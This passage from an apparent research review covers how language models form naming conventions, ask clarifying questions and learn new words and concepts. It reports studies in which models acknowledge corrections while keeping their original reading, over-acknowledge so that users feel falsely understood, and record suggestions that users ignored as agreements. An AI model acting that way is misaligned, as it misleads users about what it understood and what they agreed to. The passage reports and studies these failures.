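| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% | 99% | 58 | 56 | 5% |
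| A person and GPT-5 | 54% | about 70% | between the other two | about 30 | 24% |

The last column counts descriptions such as "the ice skater". GPT-5 pairs mostly described the figures' geometry, or mixed geometry with likenesses.

Jones and colleagues also measured how much of a figure's description carried over from one block to the next:

overlap = number of different words in both descriptions / number of different words in either

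Word overlap rose from about 0.23 to 0.43 in human pairs, while mixed pairs started at about the same level and reached only 0.30. GPT-5 pairs ended with about twice the human figure. But shortening a description lowers the overlap even when the director adds nothing new. If "leaping dancer with diamond head" becomes "leaping dancer", the overlap is only 2/5, or 0.4. So the figure for GPT-5 pairs is high partly because they tend to repeat long descriptions.

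In the mixed pairs, people often proposed a short name that GPT-5 didn't take up. Other pairs kept more of a description when it had worked than when it had failed. GPT-5 showed no clear sign of doing this when describing figures to a person. People wrote longer messages to GPT-5 than to other people.

To test whether style was the problem, the researchers ran a second experiment in which they told GPT-5 to describe figures by what they resembled, keep its messages very short and make them shorter over time. Its messages with human partners became about as short as those between people, and 59% of its partners took it for a person, compared with 12% for ordinary GPT-5 and 84% for real people. Accuracy improved a little, but both accuracy and overlap remained well below those of human pairs.

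Two copies of GPT-5 with the same instructions did very well, sending short, accurate and consistent messages. Jones and colleagues suggest that partners must interpret the figures in similar ways before they can settle on names, and that two copies of one model do this but a person and a model do not. However, the researchers had adjusted the instructions by watching GPT-5 play itself, which makes its success less surprising.

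Other results fit their explanation. When Zeng and colleagues paired GPT-5.2 with Claude Opus 4.5, accuracy in individual rounds ranged from 8% to 63%, while pairs of GPT-5.2 started above 90%. However, they ran each combination at most twice. Bingham tested six models that match pictures with text, using the first descriptions people had written for 12 tangrams. The models chose the right figure 15% to 39% of the time, compared with about 77% to 80% for people. These models are much simpler than GPT-5, but their scores show how hard it can be for a machine to see what a person sees in a tangram.

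### Would strangers have used the same words?

Two people who have never met might both call a shape "the dinosaur" because it looks like one. Partners who use the same words may therefore have agreed on them or may just have had the same idea. Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, designed a control to tell these two cases apart.

The researchers compared 45 GPT-5 pairs with 42 human pairs from an existing collection of recorded games. The players saw a board of 20 colored tangrams, and one of them described a target for the other to find. The researchers then built artificial pairs by pairing a round from one real pair with a round from another. The two rounds were about the same shape, came at about the same point in the game, and were matched as closely as possible on length and on whether the guess was right. The two players in an artificial pair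 had therefore both described the shape before, but never to each other.

If a pair's shared words come from an agreement, they should mostly disappear in the artificial pairs. About one in five turns in real human pairs contained a distinctive word or phrase that both partners used, but such turns were rare in the artificial human pairs. GPT-5 used much the same words whether or not the two players had a history together. Shared distinctive words or phrases appeared in 97.9% of turns in its real pairs and 98.2% in its artificial ones.

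GPT-5 also shortened its descriptions much less than people did. Late in the game, it still used about 90% as many content words per round as at the start, while people used about 30%. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models succeed through detailed description rather than conceptual pacts.

The control is a good one, but the measure could hardly detect a pact. A turn counted if it contained even one shared phrase, and GPT-5's turns averaged about 59 words or pieces of words, compared with seven for people, so nearly all of its turns would count. A second measure, of how much shared wording a pair used over time, showed a modest difference between real and artificial GPT-5 pairs in the middle of the game. GPT-5 pairs also had little chance to settle on names, because the researchers ended a session as soon as a player gave away the target's label. On average, GPT-5 pairs referred to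 each tangram 1.7 times, compared with 3.9 for people.

### How far do the results conflict?

Jones and colleagues say that GPT-5 pairs form conventions, and Wang and colleagues say that the pairs don't form pacts, but both found that GPT-5 wrote long descriptions, barely shortened them and reused many of the same words. The artificial pairs show that such reuse is weak evidence of an agreement, and Jones and colleagues had no comparable control.

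But the control can't explain why accuracy in their experiment rose from 56% to 99%. Jones and colleagues argue that if the two copies had already linked descriptions to figures in the same way, accuracy would have been high in the first block. More likely, the matcher learned from the feedback which figure went with which description, and could use earlier rounds in its context when a similar description came up. The pair's history clearly helped, even if it barely changed what the director wrote.

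Wang's pairs had less to gain from their history because the pieces had different colors, so a description such as "lime-green three-pronged crown" could succeed the first time. GPT-5 was right in 95% of rounds overall, but its mistakes became more common later in the game.

Neither group tried a direct test, which would be to exchange matchers between two GPT-5 pairs before the last block. If accuracy stayed near 99%, the names would work for any copy of GPT-5 that had played the game. If accuracy fell sharply, each pair would have developed names of its own.

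The results from Zeng and colleagues are harder to reconcile with the rise in accuracy. Their players could talk freely while putting 12 baskets in order in each of four rounds. Human pairs improved from 80% accuracy to over 90%, but pairs of GPT-5.2 fell from 92% to 77%. When GPT-5.2 directed a person, accuracy started at 85% and dropped by about 15 points a round.

Some of the drop in accuracy had little to do with names. In later rounds, GPT-5.2 sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order, which would lead even an attentive partner to put them in the wrong places. The researchers had also turned off the model's reasoning so that it would reply quickly. With reasoning on, GPT-5.2 pairs got between 92% and 100% right in the last round, but the researchers ran at most two games at each setting. The drop may therefore come mostly from trouble keeping track of a long task. GPT-5.2 pairs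 remained wordy even with reasoning on, and free conversation didn't lead them to shorter names.

The two experiments that paired a person with a machine agree more closely. In both, a person and a GPT-5 model did worse together than two people did. Both models date from 2025, so newer ones may be better partners.

### Rewarding short messages that work

Talking takes time and effort, so people have a reason to shorten a description once their partner understands it. A language model has no such reason unless its training supplies one. In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025) trained Google's Gemma 3 12B to take length into account.

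They had one copy of the model describe pictures to another in simulated games. At each point in a game, the speaker wrote four different messages about the same picture, and the listener guessed from each. The researchers chose the best message, u*, as follows:

u* = the message with the fewest words for which the listener's guess was right

Training then made the speaker more likely to write u*, the shortest message the listener understood, than any of the others. If the four messages have 12, 8, 5 and 3 words, and the listener understands all but the shortest, u* is the five-word message.

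The same rule favors detailed messages early in the game and brief ones later, even though the researchers didn't reward the model for writing less than it had before. Near the start, a very short message will often fail because the listener has no earlier descriptions to draw on. Later, the listener has those descriptions in its context, so a shorter message can succeed and win the comparison.

The trained speaker then played with people it had never encountered, using new pictures. Over a game with photos, its messages became 41% shorter and people's success rose by 16%. With tangrams, messages became 29% shorter and success rose by 27%. The model shortened its messages mostly by dropping words and keeping the rest, as people do. Listeners also responded faster to its messages than to those from models without this training.

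The reward had to cover both success and brevity. When the researchers rewarded only success, messages got 7% longer over the game. When they rewarded only brevity, a GPT-5-mini listener did little better than guessing.

This is good evidence that the wordiness of ordinary models comes largely from what their training rewards. But the model was always the speaker, and the person only had to choose a picture. So the model never had to adopt a name the person suggested, which GPT-5 often failed to do in the mixed pairs.

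Hua, Wang and Artzi (2025), in *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation*, trained two small models on examples of people talking instead of using a reward. They searched 2,000 television scripts for things that characters mentioned at length and later mentioned more briefly. They then trained the models to prefer the full version for a first mention and the short version for a later one. The models also learned to write a special marker before anything they were mentioning again.

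The models were tested on a game in which the speaker had to describe an everyday object, such as a dustpan, without using any part of its name. As the game went on, Gemma's messages shrank by 26%, from 42 characters to 31, and Llama's by 14%. Without this training, the models often wrote longer messages as they played. The models had not practiced the game, so they had learned a general skill of shortening repeated references.

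People still ended with much shorter messages, at about 17 characters. That figure excludes the 35.5% of human speakers who kept changing their descriptions, apparently because they thought the rules required it. People typically shorten their descriptions to a shared name in these games, but Vaduguru and colleagues also found some who never settled on a short description.

Another approach is to give a machine an explicit record of its agreements. *A Dynamic-Semantics Framework for Grounding Human Referring Expressions in Visual Perceptual Data* (2026) describes a matcher that keeps three lists: names that the partners have settled on, names they are still negotiating and names they have ruled out. Such a record would at least let someone check whether the machine had noticed a proposal. (Whether a machine can tell that it has misunderstood one is a separate problem.)

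### Machines that name things for each other

A group of machines can also settle on names without a person. In the 1990s, the computer scientist Luc Steels showed that simple programs could develop a shared vocabulary by playing naming games in pairs. No single program controlled the vocabulary. Each pair's successes and failures changed which words those two programs used later, until one word for each thing had spread through the whole group.

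In his best-known experiment, Talking Heads, the programs looked at colored geometric shapes through two cameras that could turn and tilt, so their words referred to things they could see but couldn't pick up or move. People took part too, making it an early case of humans and machines building a vocabulary together.

Sendra-Arranz, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical discovery in unknown environments orchestrated by Large Language Models*, used language models in this kind of game. They imagined robots exploring a distant moon and finding things that no human language has a word for. The experiment ran entirely in software, using ten computer-generated pictures of strange creatures, rocks and artifacts.

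In each round, the software picked two agents at random. One chose a picture and a made-up word for it, such as "dakilo". The other saw the picture but not the word, and had to give its own. The round succeeded only if the two words matched. Afterward, each agent learned the other's word and could switch to it.

Each agent gave every word it knew a confidence score from 0 to 1. A new word started at 0, gained 0.25 after a success and lost 0.20 after a failure. If one agent had used "dakilo" successfully three times and another had just invented "shoruba" for the same picture, the scores would be 0.75 and 0. A failed round between them would lower the first score to 0.55 and leave the second at 0, so the second agent would have good reason to switch to "dakilo". Words that were already common therefore tended to become more common.

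Every group reached 95% agreement. Two agents naming three objects took 16 rounds on average, and 20 agents naming ten objects took 4,572. Only two agents play in each round, so the increase per agent was much smaller. Each agent in the larger group played about 457 rounds, or 46 per object, compared with about five per object in the smaller group.

### Which part did the learning?

Each agent had three parts. The first was CLIP, a vision network that turned a picture into a list of 512 numbers. The second was a private index that stored each made-up word with the numbers for the picture it named. The third was gpt-oss-20b, a text-only language model that never received the pictures.

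When an agent saw a picture, the software compared the picture's numbers with those in the index. If an entry's similarity was at least 0.9, where 1 is a perfect match, the language model received the word for that entry. It also received a few ordinary English words that CLIP placed close to the picture, such as "rock" or "creature". The language model then decided whether to keep its word, invent one or adopt its partner's.

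The weights of CLIP and the language model stayed fixed, so the index held the lasting link between "dakilo" and a picture. If someone erased the index, the language model might still have some of the earlier conversation in its context, but it would have only those rough English words to identify the picture "dakilo" named. Sendra-Arranz and colleagues designed the agents this way so that the names would last and people could inspect them.

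We can reasonably say that the agent as a whole learned the names, much as a chatbot with saved notes can remember a definition. But the experiment is weak evidence that the language model learned what the names meant. The model mainly decided which word to use, and Steels's simpler programs had reached agreement without a language model. Researchers could test how much gpt-oss-20b added by replacing it with a fixed rule, such as having an agent switch to its partner's word whenever it has low confidence in its own word.

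The creatures were also easy for the agents to recognize, because each one always appeared in the same picture. The experiment shows that the agents could agree on labels for ten pictures, but not that they could recognize the same creature from behind or use "dakilo" for another creature of the same kind.

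## Does the machine notice when it has not understood?

In the naming games, the software compared the two agents' words after every round, so each agent always found out whether they matched. In ordinary conversation, partners have to work out for themselves whether they have understood each other. A machine that can't help with this may go on using a new word wrongly without anyone noticing.

### How people know that they have been understood

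In *Grounding in Communication*, Clark and Brennan (1991) argue that two people can treat a remark as shared only after the speaker has presented it and the listener has accepted it by giving evidence of having understood. In one recorded conversation, a man asks a woman whether she and her husband have a car. She replies "have a car?", he says "yeah", and she answers "no". In Clark and Brennan's view, when he first spoke the question he had not yet managed to ask her anything.

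The partners in a conversation need only enough evidence to believe that the listener has understood "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes". Gossip therefore needs much less checking than a telephone number. When British telephone operators read out a number, callers repeated it back over 70% of the time, because one wrong digit would have made it useless.

A listener who meets an unknown word has usually heard the remark correctly but doesn't know what it means. Suppose Ana and Ben are unpacking a kitchen, and she asks him to put the daxes on the top shelf. "Daxes?" he says, much as SHRDLU stopped at "steeple". She explains that they are the cups with two handles. He holds up a two-handled sugar bowl and asks, "So this is a dax?" She says no, a dax is for drinking from. He finds a two-handled mug and says, "This dax is chipped. Do you still want it up there?"

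Ben checks his guess by holding up the sugar bowl. In one of Clark and Brennan's examples, a listener asked about the color of a flower points to it and says, "You mean this one?" before answering. Speakers can also check their own words partway through a sentence, which Clark and Brennan call a trial reference. One speaker, unsure of a name, mentions "a man called Annegra?", the listener says "Yeah, Allegra", and the speaker continues with the corrected name. Ben's remark about the mug is the best evidence that he has understood, because he applied the corrected meaning to something Ana hadn't shown him. If he had only said "okay", she would have had much weaker evidence.

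Ben needed only one word to ask his first question. Partners in a conversation try to keep their combined effort low, so it makes sense for Ana to use the word and wait for a question instead of defining everything Ben might not know, but only if she can rely on him to ask.

Clark and Brennan also count a fitting reply as excellent evidence of understanding. A fitting reply from a language model is weaker evidence, because training makes such replies likely even when the model has misunderstood the request.

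### Models that rarely asked

Early chatbots did little of this checking. Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (*Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, 2023) took 300 typed conversations in which one person was supporting, teaching or persuading another. At each of the first person's turns, they gave GPT-3.5 the conversation so far and had it write the next message. GPT-4 then labeled the clarifying questions (which check what the partner meant), follow-up questions (which ask for more) and acknowledgments such as "I see" in the human and machine messages.

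GPT-3.5's messages were 64.3% less likely than people's to contain a follow-up question, 83.4% less likely to contain an acknowledgment and 84.8% less likely to contain a clarifying question, an average of 77.5%. The rates listed in the paper imply smaller gaps for the first two, about 50% and 76%, but these are still large. In the support conversations, people asked a clarifying question in 3% of their messages, and GPT-3.5 never did.

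The figure for acknowledgments includes only messages that did nothing but acknowledge, so "I see. Have you tried talking to them?" didn't count. In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) studied logs of real conversations with OpenAI's models and found that the models acknowledged too much, which gave users a false sense that the models had understood.

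In those logs, users asked clarifying questions in 6% of their turns and the models in 2%. But in an older collection of conversations where people played the assistant, they also asked clarifying questions in only 2% of turns. Corrections are better evidence of a problem. Users had to correct the models in 18% of turns, compared with 3% for the human assistants. The models also gave more than the user had asked for in 45% of their turns, compared with 5% for the human assistants. The human assistants mostly handled simple bookings, though, so some of the difference may come from the tasks.

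Misunderstandings also tended to recur. In one set of logs, users corrected the assistant or restated their request at the start of 12% of conversations, but once that had happened, the chance of another correction or restatement on the next turn was 30%. Early misunderstandings may cause later ones, or some requests may be hard throughout. These models are now outdated, and newer assistants ask more questions.

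### Asking at the right moment

A model may rarely ask questions because little is unclear to it. Reference games are a better test because researchers know how hard each round is. In *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty*, Ali, Sieker and colleagues (2026) showed models three grids of colored squares and a person's written description of one of them, such as "Bottom left is bright pink." The model had to choose a grid, or ask a question if it was uncertain.

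GPT-5-mini asked a question in 13% of rounds (6% of those with the least similar grids and 17% of the rest). In a separate run where it had to choose every time, it was right in 91% of all rounds, but in only 71% of the rounds where it later asked a question. So it tended to ask where it was more likely to be wrong. When it could ask but chose to answer, it was right 94% of the time, as we would expect from leaving out those harder rounds.

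Qwen2.5-VL 72B asked a clarifying question in 24% of rounds, and about as often in easy rounds as in hard ones. One was "Could you please clarify which grid you are referring to?" Like ELIZA's "I am not sure I understand you fully", it could follow any description. One of the researchers judged only 42% of the model's questions relevant. She then answered all 116, and the model's accuracy on those rounds fell from 78% to 74%. A smaller version of Qwen almost never asked questions.

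Asking also achieves little if the partner doesn't respond properly. In *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) had 40 people each solve four puzzles with GPT-4.1. One partner could see a pattern of four tiles and described it to the other, who chose from 24 similar tiles. In half the pairs, the partner giving instructions also received pictures of the other's progress.

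Pairs with these pictures solved more puzzles than pairs without them, but neither group improved with practice. In earlier studies, human partners who couldn't see each other's work made up for it by talking and checking more. The pairs in this study less often asked for clarification or corrected each other. When one person asked GPT-4.1 "is that right?", it replied that it couldn't see their progress and moved on to the next tile. It could have asked the person to describe what they had placed.

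Poelitz and colleagues also describe GPT-4.1 as forgetting corrections. In one case, a person told it to turn a tile by 90 degrees, then had to repeat the instruction when the tile came up in the next puzzle. This is weaker evidence, because the next puzzle had a different pattern, so even a careful partner might not have assumed the tile would face the same way. The study also used a model from 2025 and had no human pairs for comparison.

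### Feeling understood

Clarifying questions also affect the person who answers them. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people use what looked like a chatbot to make everyday decisions, such as choosing a lock or planning a trip. Half of them answered two questions about their preferences before getting a recommendation. The researchers had prepared all the recommendations in advance, and two of the three that each person received broke a requirement shown on the screen. For example, a user might need a smart lock within a week and say that they would fit it themselves. The chatbot would then recommend a lock they could fit themselves, but that would take two weeks to arrive.

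People who had answered questions rated the assistant's understanding of what mattered to them at 5.4 out of 7, while the others rated it at 4.9. They spent 55 seconds reading each recommendation, compared with 81 seconds for the others, and accepted 52% of the flawed ones unchanged, compared with 39%. They accepted 60% of recommendations with a flaw close to what the assistant had asked about, and 43% of those with a flaw elsewhere.

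Some of the extra acceptance was reasonable, because the recommendations matched the preferences these people had just given. They also accepted more of the correct recommendations (76% versus 61%). The experiment can't separate the effect of answering questions from that of getting a better match. But both groups received the same kinds of errors, so feeling better understood didn't indicate that the recommendation met their requirements.

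### Agreeing with a correction without acting on it

Lin, Li and colleagues (September 2026) reported in *Clarification Is Not Correction* that models can acknowledge a correction and still follow their first reading of a request. In their example, a user asks for help with a memo for "tomorrow's review", and the assistant assumes the review is a board meeting. The user then explains that the memo is for engineers who need to know why a launch failed. The assistant agrees and adds some causes, but the memo still reads as if written to impress a board.

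Lin and colleagues describe what should happen using Bayes' rule. A listener should keep several possible readings in mind, each with a probability, and update them when a clarification arrives:

p(z | D, c) ∝ p(c | z, D) × p(z | D)

Here z is a reading, D is the conversation so far, c is the clarification, and ∝ means "is proportional to". Suppose a listener thinks a board meeting is 70% likely and a meeting of engineers 30% likely. There is a 90% chance that the user would give this clarification if they meant the engineers, and a 1% chance if they meant the board. Multiplying gives 0.007 for the board and 0.27 for the engineers, so the probability of a board meeting falls to about 3%. But a listener who had been 99% sure of the board meeting would get 0.0099 and 0.009, and so still slightly favor the board after the clarification.

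These probabilities are only an illustration. The researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash short conversations in which the user made a vague request and later explained it. They then checked the models' finished work for signs of the earlier interpretation, and did not measure any probabilities inside the models.

| Task | Acknowledged the correction | Revised the work | Traces of the old reading (score) |
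|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 84.0% | 94.3% | 0.149 |
| Planning | 96.4% | 93.3% | 0.164 |
| Coding | 93.5% | 86.4% | 0.213 |

The problem was worst in coding, probably because later code depends on a programmer's early assumptions, whereas a writer can change the tone of a memo sentence by sentence. For example, a model that had written a program to count daxes might agree that sugar bowls aren't daxes but leave the program counting everything with two handles. In writing, the models revised their work more often than they acknowledged the correction, so whether a model acknowledges a correction is a poor guide to whether it has acted on it.

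The order of the information also mattered. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 50% of tasks when the clarification came before the vague request and 43% when it came after, although it had equivalent information by the end. Flash completed 55% and 46%.

In a small follow-up test, the researchers told the models to discard their earlier assumptions and start again from the clarified request. Success rose from 17.5% to 27.5%, and the measured traces of the old reading disappeared. This fits the idea that the models had been patching their first attempt, but Lin and colleagues don't rule out that the models are more generally sensitive to the order of information. Gemini 2.5 Pro also judged the results, and both models are from 2025.

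### Suggestions remembered as agreements

A personal agent, which acts for a user and keeps notes between conversations, can also lose track of what it and the user agreed. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that offers to decline sales pitches without asking first. One user accepts, while another moves on without answering. When a pitch arrives weeks later, the agent should decline it for the first user and check with the second. If its notes contain only "decline sales pitches", it can't tell the two cases apart.

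The researchers wrote pairs of histories that differed only in whether the user had accepted a suggestion or ignored it. An agent got credit for a pair only if it acted on the accepted suggestion and asked about the ignored one. Tossing a coin to choose between acting and asking would succeed on 25% of pairs. The best score in the main comparison, which combined four models with six memory arrangements, was 23%. Models that had the entire history in their context scored between 3% and 14%.

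When two complete agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis, saved ignored suggestions in their notes, they recorded 86% to 100% of them as confirmed information or facts about the user. An agent could make the same mistake with a name. If it suggested calling two-handled cups "daxes" and the user ignored the suggestion, a note saying "the user calls these daxes" would record a conceptual pact that the user never made.

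Better notes solve only part of the problem, because agents often had the evidence but didn't use it. When the researchers stated whether the user had accepted each suggestion, the score of a DeepSeek model with reasoning rose from 7% to 73%. They also built a ledger that records who suggested what, whether the user accepted it and where it applies, and made the agent check it before taking any important action. With the full history available, this raised DeepSeek's score from 6% to 56% and Qwen's from 13% to 49%.

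Real conversations are less clear-cut. In one collection of chats, users ignored 24% of the assistant's proposals and accepted another 41% only implicitly, and the agents treated these two responses in much the same way. In Clark and Brennan's account, a user who carries on normally has shown that they understood a suggestion, but they may not have agreed to it.

### Poor manners or poor understanding?

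These failures may be more than bad manners, because they can keep a learner from correcting a wrong meaning. Ben had the wrong meaning for "dax" until he tried it on the sugar bowl. A learner that can't tell what it was taught from what it guessed can't know what to check, and one that apologizes for a mistake but keeps the old meaning hasn't learned the word. Still, a person who never asks a question may understand everything, and an assistant that checked every word would be unbearable.

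*Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß, 2025) makes a similar point with the question "How old is the king of France?" Anyone who answers "65" leaves the other person thinking they both believe France has a king. The researchers asked three models questions that took false claims about German political parties for granted. They also asked directly whether the claims were true, to check whether a model that didn't object knew the claim was false. The models had significant trouble rejecting the false claims. Llama 3 8B, for example, said many voters were angry at a party for opposing permanent border controls, which the party in fact supports.

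The main reply is that training discourages models from asking questions, so their failure to ask is weak evidence that they can't notice when they haven't understood. A 2023 study by Shaikh and colleagues found good evidence that training has this effect. As they trained an open model on pairs of answers, one preferred to the other, the way it checked understanding matched people's less and less. Of the preferred answers, 13.8% contained a question, compared with 18.4% of the rejected ones. Rating replies one at a time favors answers that finish the job at once, and gives no credit for a question that would have prevented a later mistake.

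This explains why models ask so little, but not why they ask at the wrong moments. When the researchers told GPT-3.5 to ask questions where needed, its follow-up questions in the support conversations rose from 11% of messages to 42%, well above the human rate of 28%. To compare the timing of its questions with people's, they used a measure called Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

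Correcting for chance matters because questions are rare. Two people who each asked at random in 10% of messages would agree on 82% of them, mostly by not asking. For clarifying questions, kappa was 0.48 between two people but −0.02, no better than chance, between people and GPT-3.5 with the new instructions. Qwen2.5-VL 72B was also allowed to ask and did so almost indiscriminately. GPT-5-mini did much better, so at least some models can partly tell when they are likely to be wrong.

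The successful remedies also suggest that models have abilities they don't normally use. Gemini could make better use of a correction when researchers told it that its first reading no longer held and that it should start again, and DeepSeek could respect an agreement when researchers told it which suggestions the user had accepted. But this meant that the models didn't have to notice these things themselves.

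## Can a machine gain a new concept, or only a new name for old ones?

When Ben held up the sugar bowl, he was testing a guess about what "dax" meant. He could make the guess because he already had concepts of containers and handles, and he could use Ana's correction because he knew what drinking was. In *The Language of Thought* (1975), the philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that all concept learning depends on earlier concepts in this way. If Fodor was right, no lesson can give a person or a machine an entirely new concept.

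### Fodor's argument

Psychologists often describe learning a concept as forming a hypothesis about what it covers and checking that hypothesis against examples. For "dax", the right hypothesis might be:

x is a dax if and only if x is a cup with two handles

A learner can't test this without being able to think about cups, handles and the number two. Most learners can, so they have no trouble with "dax". But some concepts must be basic, meaning that they don't consist of simpler ones. If "red" is basic, the only hypothesis that captures it is:

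x is red if and only if x is red

Anyone who can form that hypothesis already has the concept, so examples can only teach them that English speakers call it "red".

Fodor also thought that most single words express basic concepts, because attempts to define them in simpler terms nearly always fail. It follows that people are born with almost all of these concepts, including ones for things that nobody has invented yet. Experience might trigger an innate concept, but Fodor didn't count that as learning. In 2008 he argued that people can't learn complex concepts either, since anyone who can form the hypothesis about two-handled cups can already think about them.

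Few philosophers accept this conclusion, but those who reject it disagree about where the argument goes wrong. Laurence and Margolis argued in *Radical Concept Nativism* (2002) that the earlier replies were inadequate, mainly because those replies kept too much of Fodor's way of setting up the problem.

One reply is that there are other ways to learn. Training a neural network doesn't involve forming hypotheses from concepts it already has, yet the network can end up with internal states that distinguish dogs from cats. A supporter of Fodor could answer that the network's design determined in advance everything it could represent. That is true, but being able to acquire a concept isn't the same as having it, just as a newborn who could learn Welsh doesn't speak it yet.

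This reply works for training, but it works much less well when a user defines a word in conversation, because the model must then interpret the definition with its existing weights.

### How children might get to "seven"

Susan Carey, who studied how children learn "chromium" and the number words, accepts that some concepts are innate but argues that children can build new basic ones from them. She calls the process bootstrapping. In the case of counting, it has four steps:

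1. The child memorizes "one, two, three, four" and so on as a list, much like a nursery rhyme.
2. She learns what "one" means, then "two" and "three", by linking each word to sets small enough for her to keep track of every object.
3. She notices that the next word on the list goes with a set that has one more object.
4. She extends this to the rest of the list, so that "seven" means one more than "six".

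In Carey's view, the child couldn't have expressed "seven" before this, because she can't keep track of seven separate objects at once and none of her earlier concepts could represent the number. The memorized words act as placeholders, related to each other by their order before most of them mean anything. In *Bootstrapping & the origin of concepts* (2004), Carey compares this with the history of mathematics, where the concept of number at first covered only positive integers and later included zero, fractions and negative numbers.

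The third step is the easiest to dispute. To notice that each number word means one more than the word before it, the child seems to need the concepts "next" and "one more" already. A supporter of Fodor could say that she is testing a hypothesis she could already form. The first few words also fit other rules, such as a list that starts again at "one" after "ten", so a defender of bootstrapping has to explain why she doesn't choose one of those. In *On Learning New Primitives in the Language of Thought*, a reply to the philosopher Georges Rey, Carey (2014) still defended the view that bootstrapping creates new basic concepts.

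If a user teaches a language model that "dax" means a cup with two handles, Fodor and Carey would probably agree that the model has gained a name for a combination of old concepts, because it could already represent such a cup. They would say the same of trained words such as "~short", which also named things the model could already do.

Fodor and Carey would disagree about a harder lesson. Suppose a user taught a model 20 invented terms defined mostly by their relations to each other, and the model gradually worked out how to apply them. Fodor would say the model's success proved it could express the terms' meanings all along. Carey could say the terms had been placeholders for concepts the model lacked, but only if someone had shown before the lesson that it lacked them. Three lines of research have tested models on rules and languages that were new to them, but none included that check.

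### Combining new words

Even if every new concept is a combination of old ones, a learner still has to combine them correctly. In 1988, Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks had no reliable way to do this. Someone who understands "the dog chased the cat" also understands "the cat chased the dog", but they thought a network might easily learn one without the other.

Lake and Baroni (2023) took up this challenge in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*. They invented small languages whose sentences stood for rows of colored circles. In one, "dax" meant a red circle, "lug" a blue one and "zup" a yellow one. "Fep" meant "three times", so "lug fep" meant three blue circles. "Kiki" reversed the order, so "dax kiki lug" meant blue then red. The learner saw 14 examples and then had to produce the circles for ten new sentences. "Zup" appeared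 in the examples only by itself, so the learner had to combine its meaning with that of "fep" to work out that "zup fep" meant three yellow circles.

The researchers trained a network on 100,000 puzzles like this. The rules changed with each puzzle, so the network had to work out each language from its examples, as models trained with Minnow had to work out missing words. With its weights fixed, the network got about 82% of answers exactly right on new languages. Twenty-five people averaged about 81%, and GPT-4 got 58% at best.

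The network also made the same kinds of mistakes as people, such as translating word by word and ignoring "kiki", but the researchers had put such mistakes into its practice answers, which makes the similarity less impressive. In tests on standard collections of sentences, the network was wrong less than 1% of the time when it used a new word in a familiar structure. But it failed completely when the answer had to be longer than any it had practiced, or when the sentence had a more complex structure.

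This is strong evidence that a network can combine new words systematically. But the test was designed to measure recombination, and the network had practiced with the same kinds of rules. The people were recombining too, since they already had the ideas of repeating and reversing and only had to learn which word stood for which idea.

### Kalamang from one book

Fewer than 200 people speak Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea, and almost none of it appears online, so it provides a natural version of the invented-language test. In *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book*, Tanzer and colleagues (2023) gave language models a grammar of Kalamang, a word list and some translated sentences, then asked them to translate new ones. They scored the translations from 0 to 100 by how closely the spelling matched the correct translation. The best models scored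 44.7 into English and 45.8 into Kalamang, while a person who had studied the same materials scored 51.6 and 57.0. In 2024, Google reported that Gemini 1.5 translated into Kalamang about as well as that person.

*Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* (Aycock, Stap and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the models had learned from the book's explanations, as a student would, or had used it mainly as a phrase book. The researchers separated the book's translated examples from its explanations and used a similar score that also takes word order into account.

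| What Gemini 1.5 Flash was given | Into Kalamang | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| The book's explanations | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| A word list | 29.1 | 27.9 |
| The book's translated examples | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| The whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Five similar examples for each word in the sentence | 38.9 | 33.4 |

The translated examples made up less than a fifth of the book but accounted for most of its benefit. The whole book did better than its examples alone in only one translation direction. Aycock and colleagues attribute that difference to vocabulary, because scores across all their setups rose with the share of the test's words that appeared in the material. The setup in the last row used less than a hundredth as much text as the whole book but translated better into Kalamang.

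In the book's sentence "Bal se sor=at na" ("The dog ate the fish"), "bal" means "dog", "sor" means "fish", and the ending "=at" marks the fish as the thing eaten. A model that has matched "bal" with "dog" and "sor" with "fish" can get most of the sentence right without knowing what "=at" does. The score also gives credit for every matching stretch of letters, so a wrong ending lowers it only slightly. The score is therefore not very sensitive to what a model might have learned from the explanations.

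The same researchers tested grammar more directly by having Gemini choose between a real Kalamang sentence and a version with its words in a different order. The model did best when given the translated examples plus a standardized description of the language's grammatical features, taken from a database. Its accuracy was then up to eight points higher than when it was given the whole book. So it could use some facts about grammar if they came in a suitable form.

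In *Read it in Two Steps*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion about Zhuang, a language of southern China. The models mainly struggled to find the relevant rule in a grammar. Given the right rule, they could apply it if it was simple, but they had trouble with complicated ones. Translations improved when the researchers rewrote the rules as computer code. All these models are now old, and current ones may get more from a book's explanations.

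A model that learns Kalamang from a book mostly learns new names. "Bal" is another word for "dog". Even "=at" is only a new way to mark the object of a verb, which English shows by word order. A person learning from the same book would also start from English concepts and could eventually acquire one that English lacks, but a translation score can't show when that has happened.

### Games without instructions

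In both of these tests, the machine was given words and had to work out their meanings. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes 135 simple video games that contain no words, letters, numbers or familiar symbols. The player sees a grid of colored cells and can press a few buttons or, in some games, click on a cell. Nobody explains what the buttons do or how to win. Later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

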